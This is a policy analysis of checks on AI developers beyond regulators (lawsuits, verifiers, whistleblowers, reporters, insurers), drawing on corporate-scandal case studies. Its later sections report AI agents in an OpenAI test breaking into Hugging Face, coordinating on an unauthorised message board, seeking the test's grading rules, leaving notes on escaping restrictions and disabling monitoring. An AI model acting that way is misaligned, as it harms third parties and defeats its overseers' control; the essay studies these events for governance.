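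An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The task force would have to persuade a judge that a state law violated the Constitution or conflicted with valid federal law, which is harder when Congress has passed no statute on frontier models. The order also does not affect ordinary negligence claims. Even without a court victory, the threat to funding could lead legislators in a state that needs the money to weaken a bill before passing it.

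A national standard can replace state rules only if it contains rules of its own. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House had been sceptical of imposing strict requirements on companies. If Trump succeeded in overriding state rules while Congress passed nothing, no government would require much of developers. A federal override could also weaken several checks at once.

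| Proposal | Lawsuits against developers | State AI laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's private governance | No tort claims over customers' misuse of a certified developer's models | Civil rights and consumer protection laws still apply | Academic proposal, later turned into model legislation |
| California SB 813 | Certified developers protected from tort claims | No federal override | Failed in the 2026 session |
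| Connecticut pilot | A certificate helps the defence but does not block a claim | Adds a voluntary state scheme | Enacted in spring 2026 |
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Common-law claims preserved | Laws on model development blocked for three years | Replaced in part by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Most claims probably survive | New duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports blocked, with no expiry date | Revised to allow stricter state laws; not passed |
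| Trump's executive order | Ordinary negligence claims unaffected | In force unless a court blocks them or a state repeals them | Signed in December 2025 |

### Verifiers that developers choose and pay

In most of these certification schemes, a developer would choose and pay its own verifier. Weil compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that sold mortgage-backed securities paid agencies to rate them, and an agency that graded strictly could lose business to a more generous rival. Many top-rated securities later proved nearly worthless. An AI verifier that wants a developer's business next year has a similar reason to be lenient.

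Letting developers choose their verifier can cause trouble even if every verifier is honest. Suppose a state approves five verifiers, each with an independent 10% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous developer. If the developer can approach them one after another and hide its failures, its chance of obtaining a certificate is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The FRONTIER Act would make hiding failures harder by requiring verifiers to send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time. But a developer could still choose the verifier with the most lenient reputation.

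Supporters reply that the government can discipline verifiers by licensing them. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it verified turned out to have inadequate protections. A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Congress's auditors would also report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry.

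Weil answers that licensing brings back the problem that private verifiers were supposed to solve. To catch a lenient verifier, officials need enough expertise to question its technical judgement and enough independence to resist powerful companies. A government with such officials would have less need for private verifiers.

This answer is only partly convincing, because checking a sample of someone else's work takes fewer people than doing all of it. The bill would let officials order a repeat assessment to test a verifier's findings, which even an understaffed regulator could do occasionally. But a captured regulator might never order one. Revoking a licence works best when mistakes are discovered quickly, and a verifier that underestimates the risk of a rare catastrophe might keep its licence for many years.

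Both the June draft and the July bill would also have protected verifiers from lawsuits. If a catastrophe followed a careless assessment, victims could sue the verifier only over death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct, not just negligence. Without some protection, few organisations would risk billions in damages for an assessment fee. But this much protection would leave the licensing official as almost the only check on a careless verifier. Weil's alternative is compulsory insurance, under which the company making the assessment would lose money if it was wrong.

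Changing who chooses and pays the verifier could solve much of the problem without insurance. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, in an experiment published in 2013. Factories normally hired their own auditors, who often reported false readings just below the legal limit. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. Rechecking an AI assessment would be harder, because the risk of an AI catastrophe is much harder to measure than pollution. But officials could assign verifiers at random without knowing how to judge a model.

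The case for certification would be stronger if verifiers regularly refused to pass paying clients, and if certified developers had fewer serious incidents than similar uncertified ones. Proof that state rules had forced developers to withdraw useful products, or had imposed contradictory requirements, would support a single national standard. If nearly every applicant received a certificate, that would suggest Weil is right. Connecticut's pilot could provide some of this evidence, but if only careful companies apply, it will be hard to tell whether the verifiers contributed to their good record.

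## What each check did when regulators failed in other industries

AI verifiers have almost no track record, and lawsuits, insurance, leaks and reporting about AI have only a short one. These checks have a much longer record in other industries, and the broadest evidence comes from corporate fraud.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), whose study *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* linked rewards to whistleblowing in health care, also tried to identify who first exposed each fraud in their sample. They started with 2,171 class actions that shareholders had filed against companies between 1996 and 2004. They kept American companies with at least $750 million in assets and removed cases that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million, which left 216 alleged frauds. For each one, they read about 800 news articles to find whose actions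 first led to its exposure. They sometimes credited someone other than the person the newspapers had praised. At the energy company Enron, for example, they credited the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal* rather than the executive Sherron Watkins.

Managers or directors revealed 64 of the frauds themselves, mostly after a change of leadership or during a financial crisis. The table shows who exposed the other 152. The last column gives more weight to frauds that led to larger fines and settlements.

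| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of cases | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| News media and academics | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
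| Securities and Exchange Commission | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients and competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

Employees, the media and law firms together exposed 51 of the 152 frauds, or about a third. Regulators exposed 30, or about a fifth. Insurers are not listed among those who exposed the frauds, although they sell the policies that protect directors against lawsuits over them.

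Lawyers rarely discovered a fraud, but they may have deterred some by making companies pay. Dyck and colleagues conclude that private lawsuits cannot stop fraud unless other people expose it. Reporters did best on the largest frauds, probably because a scoop about a famous company helps a career. Those who broke such stories were more likely than comparable colleagues to move to a better job. Some of their scoops may have come from employees, since the study credited a newspaper whenever its story mentioned no other source.

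Auditors, by contrast, had an incentive not to expose fraud. Half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came to light in some other way. This supports Weil's worry about AI verifiers that developers choose and pay.

### The frauds that nobody finds

*How pervasive is corporate fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate how many corporate frauds stay hidden. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large American listed companies. After Enron's troubles became public in late 2001, new auditors, reporters and short sellers examined Andersen's former clients with unusual care.

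Suppose this scrutiny exposed old frauds at nine in every 100 former Andersen clients, while the usual amount of attention exposed them at three in every 100 other companies. If fraud had been equally common in both groups, the usual attention must have missed at least two frauds out of three:

Share of frauds normally detected ≤ 3% ÷ 9% = one third

The best estimate is that one third of corporate frauds are caught, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. The true share could be lower, because even the extra scrutiny of Andersen's clients probably missed some frauds. The estimate implies that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. The method would fail if Andersen's clients had been more dishonest than other companies to begin with, but earlier research found no sign that they were.

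Together, the two studies suggest that about 33 of every 100 frauds come to light. Employees, the media and law firms expose about eight of those 33, and regulators about five. These figures are approximate because the studies define fraud somewhat differently. They also concern lies to investors, which employees can usually recognise as wrong. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous may be less sure, and colleagues may disagree.

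### Wirecard

Wirecard, a payments company based near Munich, belonged to Germany's leading share index when it admitted in June 2020 that €1.9 billion was missing. It filed for insolvency three days later. The *Financial Times* (*FT*) had been questioning its accounts since April 2015.

In January 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that Wirecard staff in Singapore had used forged and backdated contracts. The German financial regulator, BaFin, opened an investigation within two days, but it was looking at whether short sellers had manipulated the market. BaFin then banned short selling of Wirecard's shares for two months and filed a criminal complaint against the *FT* journalists.

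BaFin also asked the private accounting panel responsible for the first check of listed companies' accounts to examine Wirecard. The panel had received a whistleblower's allegations in September 2016, during an earlier examination, and had ended that examination in December without finding anything wrong. This time it chose to wait for an outside audit and completed its findings in July 2020, after Wirecard collapsed.

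More money would probably not have helped. ESMA, the European Union's markets regulator, judged in its *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) that BaFin and the panel had adequate resources and highly skilled staff. ESMA was more concerned about BaFin's independence. BaFin reported to the finance ministry often and in detail, sometimes before acting, and some of its employees had traded Wirecard shares. ESMA found no concrete evidence that the ministry had interfered. The failure looks more like capture than a lack of resources, but nobody has proved that Wirecard controlled BaFin. ESMA was not a neutral judge, because it had approved the short-selling ban.

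The *FT* needed outside sources to get the Wirecard story. According to Ponsford's *Wirecard* (2021), the reporter Dan McCrum started with a hedge fund manager's tip in 2014, and the turning point came when whistleblowers came forward. One was Pav Gill, a Wirecard lawyer in Singapore. According to an *FT* article in the NZ Herald, Gill had helped start an internal investigation, but the executive in charge of the Asian business took it over. Wirecard forced Gill out in September 2018. He had kept incriminating documents for protection but did not know what to do with them until his mother contacted the *FT*.

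Publishing the stories cost the *FT* well over £100,000 in legal fees. Hackers targeted McCrum, and private detectives followed reporters and sources around London. Someone also offered McCrum's editor $10 million to stop the stories. In Besley and Prat's model, a story that only one outlet can prove is cheap to suppress, but the *FT* refused the money.

Not every authority was as hostile as BaFin. In the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Q&A*, the reporter Stefania Palma recalled that police in Singapore raided Wirecard's offices within days of the first story. BaFin told the committee that it had been investigating possible collusion with short sellers, not the journalism. German prosecutors dropped the case against the reporters only after Wirecard collapsed.

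Other checks did badly, including Wirecard's auditor. EY approved the company's accounts year after year, and a confidential report to the German parliament found that it had failed to scrutinise the Asian business central to the fraud, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*. The former chief executive, Markus Braun, who denies wrongdoing, is still on trial, and Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) reported that the verdict should come on 14 January 2027. About 50,000 shareholders will probably get nothing, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München* (2026).

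### Opioid painkillers

American officials knew far more about opioids than BaFin knew about Wirecard. Manufacturers and distributors had to report their shipments to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which also set annual limits on production. Yet the DEA raised the limit for the painkiller oxycodone by 400% between 2002 and 2013, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Justice Department slams DEA for allowing dramatic oxycodone production increase* (2019). In its *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts*, the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General also criticised the agency for failing to use its data and its strongest enforcement powers effectively.

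Some officials did act against distributors. The Press Herald reported that Joseph Rannazzisi led DEA cases against more than a dozen of them from 2006 and left in 2015 after the agency forced him out. In 2016, after the industry lobbied, Congress made it harder for the DEA to freeze suspicious shipments. The public learned how the law had passed only in 2017, when Rannazzisi spoke to *The Washington Post* and *60 Minutes*.

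By 2001 newspapers were reporting overdoses on OxyContin, a brand of oxycodone, and West Virginia had sued the drug's maker, Purdue Pharma. Purdue settled the case in 2004 for $10 million. Much of the evidence stayed under seal, so this early lawsuit gave other states and patients little they could use.

West Virginia also shows how an election can affect a public lawsuit. Eric Eyre, a reporter at the *Charleston Gazette-Mail*, got a tip in 2013 that the distributor Cardinal Health had helped pay for the new attorney general's inaugural party. The previous attorney general had sued Cardinal, and the new one's wife had lobbied for the company. The state still continued the case, and Cardinal settled for $20 million. Eyre's newspaper persuaded a judge to unseal records from the litigation, and in 2016 it reported that distributors had sent 780 million pills to the state in six years.

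Thousands of local governments later sued, and a federal judge in Ohio, Dan Polster, made the DEA give them its shipment data. But Polster would not let newspapers see it because, in his view, "discovery is a private process", Courthouse News reported. The DEA and some drug companies wanted the data kept secret, according to KUNC. *The Washington Post* and the *Gazette-Mail*'s owner appealed, and the appeals court set aside Polster's order in *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation* (Clay, 2019).

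The data showed that companies had shipped 76 billion pills in seven years, with annual shipments rising from 8.4 billion in 2006 to 12.6 billion in 2012, AP reported. Other exhibits revealed how distributors had tried to get around the rules on suspicious orders, according to UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Washington Post Opioid Collection*. The DEA had the evidence in its computers for years, but it took the governments' lawyers to extract it and the newspapers to make it public.

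Drug companies have agreed to pay more than $50 billion over opioids. The main national settlement with distributors came in 2021, some 20 years after the first warnings. Insurers mostly got involved to avoid paying. In 2022, for example, the Ohio Supreme Court ruled that one insurer did not have to defend a distributor against local governments' claims.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX on its behalf. This saved the FAA from hiring thousands of engineers, but it made the agency depend on the manufacturer. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who did such work reported signs of undue pressure.

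Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that pushed the plane's nose down if a single sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered the software on a Lion Air flight, which crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that the 737 MAX might have 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on it. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed for a similar reason, killing 157.

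In June 2018, four months before the first crash, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, urged Boeing to stop production, but Boeing kept the line running. Pierson was worried about exhausted workers and manufacturing mistakes rather than the software, so a pause might not have prevented the crashes. Still, the case shows that an internal warning can achieve little when the managers who receive it are behind schedule.

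Reporters came close to exposing Boeing's faulty safety analysis before the second crash. Two weeks after the first crash, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had not told pilots about the software. Dominic Gates of *The Seattle Times* then learned from engineers that the safety analysis had understated how far the software could move the tail. He sent detailed questions to Boeing and the FAA four days before the second crash, but published the story a week after it.

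China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019 and Europe did so on 12 March, a day before the FAA. Courts dealt mainly with the aftermath. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA, and most of the victims' families settled. That year the insurers of Boeing's directors also funded a $237.5 million settlement with shareholders. There is no public record of insurers questioning the software before the crashes.

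### The Post Office's Horizon software

In Britain, the courts did much of the harm in the Post Office scandal. The state-owned Post Office runs most of its branches through self-employed sub-postmasters. From 1999 it made them use Horizon, Fujitsu accounting software that sometimes showed shortfalls when no money was missing. By 2015 courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon evidence, and the Post Office itself had brought about 700 of the prosecutions.

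No regulator supervised those prosecutions, and ministers accepted the Post Office's assurances that the software was reliable. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. The sub-postmasters could rarely produce any, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the technical records. In 2007 Lee Castleton, who had no lawyer, lost a case over a shortfall of about £26,000, and the judge ordered him to pay £321,000 in legal costs. In 2013 a barrister warned the Post Office that Fujitsu's expert witness had not told courts about known bugs, but the people who had been convicted did not learn of this advice until 2020.

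*Computer Weekly*, a trade magazine, published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in May 2009. It could begin without an insider because the victims had seen the false shortfalls on their own screens. An insider helped in 2015, when Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, told the BBC that staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied.

A lawsuit by 555 claimants was the decisive step. Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster, led it, and a commercial litigation funder paid for it. Discovery gave the claimants' expert access to Fujitsu's records of known errors, and in December 2019 the judge ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls. The claimants had already settled for £57.75 million. Legal costs and the funder's share left them with about £12 million, or roughly £22,000 each, though the government later agreed to pay more. Most convictions stood until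 2024, when a television drama about the case prompted Parliament to overturn them by statute.

Anyone accused because of an AI system's output could face the same difficulty, since the developer would hold most of the evidence about the system's errors. A court is a useful check on software only if the person challenging the software can get that evidence.

### Which checks worked without the regulator

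The table measures time from the first prominent public warning to the event that forced a change.

| Case | How oversight failed | What the early warnings relied on | Time to decisive action | What else failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wirecard | BaFin pursued the company's critics | A hedge fund's tip, then leaked documents | About 5 years, to the 2020 collapse | Auditor, accounting panel |
| Opioids | The DEA raised production limits and enforced its rules weakly | Visible overdoses, later court records | About 20 years, to the 2021 settlement | Early lawsuits, insurers |
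| 737 MAX | The FAA relied on Boeing's own employees | A crash, then pilots and engineers | About 4 months, to the 2019 grounding | Internal warnings, insurers |
| Horizon | Nobody supervised the prosecutions | Victims' own accounts | About 10 years, to the 2019 judgment | Criminal and civil courts |

Reporters kept working in all four cases while officials were hostile, passive or absent, but they depended on other people for nearly everything they could prove. They needed insiders most in the Wirecard case, where the fraud was invisible from outside, and least in the Horizon case.

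Whistleblowers, by contrast, had no effect until someone outside the organisation took them seriously. Wirecard's accounting panel had an insider's allegations almost four years before the collapse, and Boeing had Pierson's warning. Gill and Roll made a difference by going to reporters, although a court also heard Roll's evidence. Employees and reporters therefore depend on each other, and if every newspaper finds a story too legally risky to publish, employees lose their best audience.

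Courts did not need a regulator's permission to act, and they obtained evidence that nobody else could. The opioid plaintiffs even used them to get evidence from the regulator. But courts could act only after somebody brought a strong case and paid for it. The sub-postmasters had the same facts in 2007 as in 2019, but in 2007 they had too little money and too few claimants.

In the four cases, no insurer exposed the problem, and none is known to have forced an early correction. This fits the disappointing record of cyber insurance better than the hopeful example of nuclear power. The evidence is weak, though, because if an insurer had quietly made a client fix a fault, there would have been no scandal to examine.

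Foreign authorities were a useful backup in the Wirecard and Boeing cases. A company with great influence over its own government may have much less over another country's. The European Commission could be a similar check on American AI developers if it can get the information it needs.

### How fame distorts the record

All four cases are famous because somebody eventually exposed them. Scandals that every check missed remain unknown, so these cases can show that a check can work without a regulator, but not how often it does. The Arthur Andersen study suggests that only a third of frauds are normally exposed. If the same is true of other scandals, judging reporters and whistleblowers by the well-known ones will make them look much more reliable than they are.

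The record can also understate the effect of these checks, because it would omit a company that fixed a dangerous product for fear of a lawsuit or a newspaper story. The studies of newspaper closures capture some of this deterrence, since they compare ordinary companies rather than scandals. No comparable study covers AI developers.

Wirecard's exposure also depended on chance. Gill was ready to take another job and forget the affair until Wirecard tried to ruin his reputation. McCrum believes that Wirecard's executives hoped to escape detection by merging with Deutsche Bank, Germany's largest bank. If they had left Gill alone and completed the merger, the missing €1.9 billion might have gone unnoticed in a much larger set of accounts.

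## How the four checks performed after the break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face happened less than five months ago, far more recently than those scandals, and no court has made findings about it. But it already shows how quickly the same checks respond to a frontier developer and whose information they use.

The attack came from AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI had switched off their usual safety filters for a hacking test, and the agents apparently broke into Hugging Face to find information about that test.

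### From the first alarm to the lawsuit

Hugging Face detected the attack and stopped it without help. It announced the break-in on 16 July, when, according to KQED, OpenAI had not yet connected the attack to its own testing. The first alarm therefore came from the victim, an AI company with the skills to investigate, which most businesses lack.

OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible for the break-in. Three days later Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company had not noticed the attack for a week. The sources also described earlier warning signs. An agent had left notes explaining how others could free themselves from OpenAI's internal restrictions, and some tests had ended with monitoring systems disconnected. Four people familiar with the company's practices said employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from so many tests. Hugging Face saw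 only the attack, so it could not have revealed any of this.

On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general repeated these details in a letter to Sam Altman, which the Iowa Attorney General (2026) published. They told OpenAI to stop such tests until it could run them safely, to preserve its records and to protect employees who reported wrongdoing. Nearly all their evidence came from news stories and the two companies' announcements. Within ten days, officials in 15 states had acted on what a few insiders told one news agency. All 15 are Republicans, but President Trump's opposition to AI regulation did not deter them.

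| Date in 2026 | Event | Time since Hugging Face's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | 5 days |
| 24 July | Reuters reports that OpenAI missed the attack for a week | 8 days |
| 3 August | 15 attorneys general write to OpenAI | 18 days |
| August | The nonprofit evaluator METR publishes its investigation | 2 to 6 weeks |
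| 21 August | Alabama announces an investigation and a subpoena | 5 weeks |
| Early September | California announces a formal investigation | 7 weeks |
| 29 September | *The New York Times* reports that executives dismissed safety warnings | 11 weeks |
| 30 September | California serves a subpoena | 11 weeks |
| 9 October | OpenAI announces that it has fired three safety researchers | 12 weeks |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 18 weeks |

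California took four months to sue, which is fast for a state lawsuit, but by then OpenAI had moved on from GPT-5.6, one of the models involved in the break-in, to its GPT-6 generation.

The best chance to prevent the attack came before any of these dates, when employees gave the warnings that the *Times* later reported.

Hugging Face had reported the attack to the FBI, and Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* noted reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. The case therefore tests how the checks work alongside slow regulators, rather than without any.

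### METR's access and the states' subpoenas

METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had been communicating on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, adds that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems.

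METR also concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. This corrected the 15 attorneys general, who had relied on early reports when they wrote that the agents were trying to steal an answer key and cheat. The difference could affect how a developer prevents another attack, since hiding the answers would not stop an agent that was looking for the grading rules. A reporter would have struggled to establish the agents' aim without access to their records.

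OpenAI gave METR that access voluntarily, whereas a company that receives a subpoena has to comply or persuade a judge to cancel or narrow it. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena for all potentially relevant documents, to find out whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection laws. California served its own about six weeks later, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

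The two methods also suit different questions. METR studied what the agents did and why. The subpoena from the Alabama Attorney General (2026) requires OpenAI to give the date, location and names of all attendees for any meeting it is asked to identify. A lawyer could use that information to work out which managers knew about a danger and allowed the tests to continue. An evaluator whose access depends on the company's goodwill is less likely to ask about this.

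So far, though, the public has learned more about the attack from the voluntary investigation than from the compulsory ones. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He can ask a judge to make the company hand over more, but that takes time. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with his office.

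On the day California sued, OpenAI announced that METR and three other organisations would assess its systems before release. The assessors can publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The agreement makes outside access more regular, but it doesn't give anyone the power to demand it.

### What California claims

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims. The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models in secure conditions under constant watch, when it knew its safeguards were inadequate. The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance because it endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected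 computer. Mills (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, writes that this appears to be the first time an American state has applied nuisance law to the behaviour of AI agents in internal tests.

Neither claim depends on SB 53, whose reporting duty did not cover this kind of test. Bonta could still sue under older, more general laws. Without them, the exemption might have left him without a case.

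To show that the attack was foreseeable, Bonta cites OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade. He also quotes current and former employees who warned of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. These general warnings do not prove that a particular test was careless, but they make it harder for the company to claim it was surprised. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had already escaped, which would be more specific evidence.

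Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He also seeks civil penalties, which Mills puts at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. There are two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the OpenAI Group. If a court treated 80 escapes as 80 violations by each, the penalty would be trivial:

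80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

The maximum penalty depends heavily on what the judge counts as a violation. If the judge counted a million Californians misled by OpenAI's assurances, the maximum would be $5 billion.

An order to change how OpenAI tests models might matter more than the money, but a judge would have to decide what safe testing requires. Current industry practice offers little guidance. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR and similar groups have told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests.

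OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri added that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. In August, Fortune (2026) had written that OpenAI wanted California's rules to go beyond reporting. The company's point about its rivals is fair, since some have had similar incidents, but their failures would not show that OpenAI's tests were safe or that its public assurances were true.

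OpenAI does not dispute that its models broke into Hugging Face, and it says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The allegations that OpenAI knew the test environment was flawed, broke its own policies and misled the public are still unproven.

### More than 80 incidents and 27 disclosures

Bonta also writes in his complaint that OpenAI "recently admitted" to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure that neither reporters nor METR had published. The company had by then told the public about 27 incidents, according to *失控80多次只公开披露27起，OpenAI被加州总检察长告了！* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper 北京日报 (Beijing Daily).

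OpenAI had been releasing cases in batches. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* covered one batch in September, and *Fortune* reported a total of 19 by 16 October. But the public cases may differ in kind from the admitted ones, since they include agents that disabled safety monitoring while working inside OpenAI rather than being tested.

If each public case was a single incident, the gap is at least 54 (81 − 27). It would be larger if some of the 27 cases happened outside testing, because fewer of the admitted incidents would then be public. It would be smaller if OpenAI had grouped several incidents into one public case. Grouping can change the count a lot, since the attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents and seems to count as one incident.

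At least one of the 80 or so incidents had been disclosed, although Mills describes them all as undisclosed. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Bonta calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and OpenAI had announced that attack in July. The total also doesn't measure severity, since an agent that opened a forbidden web page might count the same as one that broke into a company.

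At least one of the other incidents looks serious. The complaint mentions attacks on foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information, probably including a breach of an Australian Medicare portal in June. Australia's government learned of that breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

It is unclear whether a subpoena compelled OpenAI to reveal the total. The complaint's introduction does not connect the admission to a particular demand, and it alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. Bonta seems to have obtained the number without the records behind it. OpenAI may have volunteered the number in discussions, but it was talking to an office that could issue subpoenas and sue, which gave the office leverage that reporters lacked.

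Publishing the number may help other victims discover that an OpenAI agent attacked them. But the lawsuit could discourage openness. Boone reports that Bonta supports his case with OpenAI's October disclosure about disabled monitoring and its research on how hard capable models are to supervise. He would have had less to quote against a rival that published neither. A rule that made every developer report such incidents would remove the advantage of staying silent.

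### Why OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an internal investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

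The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was how they had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three said in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company may want an evaluator to investigate and still limit what its employees can send. If a researcher gave METR a file that the access agreement did not cover, OpenAI could consider it a leak even if the researcher considered it normal cooperation. No court has ruled on the dispute, but it would help to see the messages, METR's access agreement and how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same policies.

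METR had already published its report in August, so OpenAI did not fire the researchers to stop its publication. Five weeks after the announcement, OpenAI named METR as one of its four outside assessors. That suggests OpenAI did not object to METR as such, but it does not show that employees can speak to METR freely. An evaluator needs staff to explain confusing records and mention tests it has not heard about, and its access is less useful if they are afraid to do so.

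The 15 attorneys general had told OpenAI in August not to punish anyone for protected whistleblowing. But most whistleblower laws protect reports to managers or officials, and METR is a private organisation, so the researchers might have little protection even if their account is correct.

### An attorney general who had approved the company's plans

Bonta had already dealt with OpenAI in 2025, when he was one of the officials who cleared its restructuring as a for-profit company. In return, OpenAI signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The agreement gave his office a closer view of the company than most states had.

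It also put him in an awkward position, because if OpenAI's internal oversight failed, people will ask why he accepted it. In May, two months before the break-in, more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups were pressing him to revisit the agreement after new evidence emerged in Elon Musk's lawsuit (Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026)).

This could have made Bonta reluctant to act, or eager to prove that he had not been too lenient. His lawsuit is strong evidence that OpenAI had not captured his office. Still, its two claims rest on general state law rather than on a breach of the 2025 agreement. There may be a good legal reason for this, such as better remedies, but it also makes the agreement's weaknesses less central to the case. A settlement that left the agreement unchanged would raise the same doubt about his independence.

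The other attorneys general provided some protection against a conflict of interest in one office. The 15 who wrote in August belonged to the party opposing Bonta's, and they acted a month before he announced his formal investigation. OpenAI would still have faced Alabama's subpoena if he had done nothing.

### Insurers and the missing private claim

No insurer has played a visible part. The 15 attorneys general listed 11 categories of material for OpenAI to preserve, from agents' notes to employees' complaints, and insurance was not among them. Bonta's public allegations also have not focused on whether an insurer inspected the test environment or required better containment.

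This is weak evidence that insurers did nothing, because OpenAI's insurers could have asked hard questions or raised its premium privately. An insurer's influence might become public if OpenAI lost its cover and had to explain why. It might also become public if Hugging Face had its own insurance and made a claim, because an insurer that pays a victim can usually sue whoever caused the loss.

California's lawsuit also differs from the private claims that most theories of liability rely on. The attack injured nobody, and any compensation Hugging Face could win would probably be small for a company of OpenAI's size. After a near miss like this one, court pressure on a developer therefore depends largely on whether an elected official decides to sue.

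## Events that weaken several checks at once

When 15 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI after the break-in at Hugging Face, they relied heavily on what a few insiders had told Reuters. If those insiders had kept quiet, both the reporters and the attorneys general would have had much less information. Checks that look separate can therefore form a chain in which the later ones cannot act until someone inside the company speaks.

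### When every check waits for an insider

Suppose an insider discloses a serious danger with a probability of 0.4. Only then can a court, an insurer and a newspaper act, and each does so with a probability of 0.5, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them acts is:

0.4 × (1 − 0.5³) = 0.35, or 35%

| Change to the chain | Chance that at least one acts |
|---|---|
| None | 35% |
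| Add a fourth actor like the other three | 37.5% |
| Make the court, the insurer and the newspaper certain to act | 40% |
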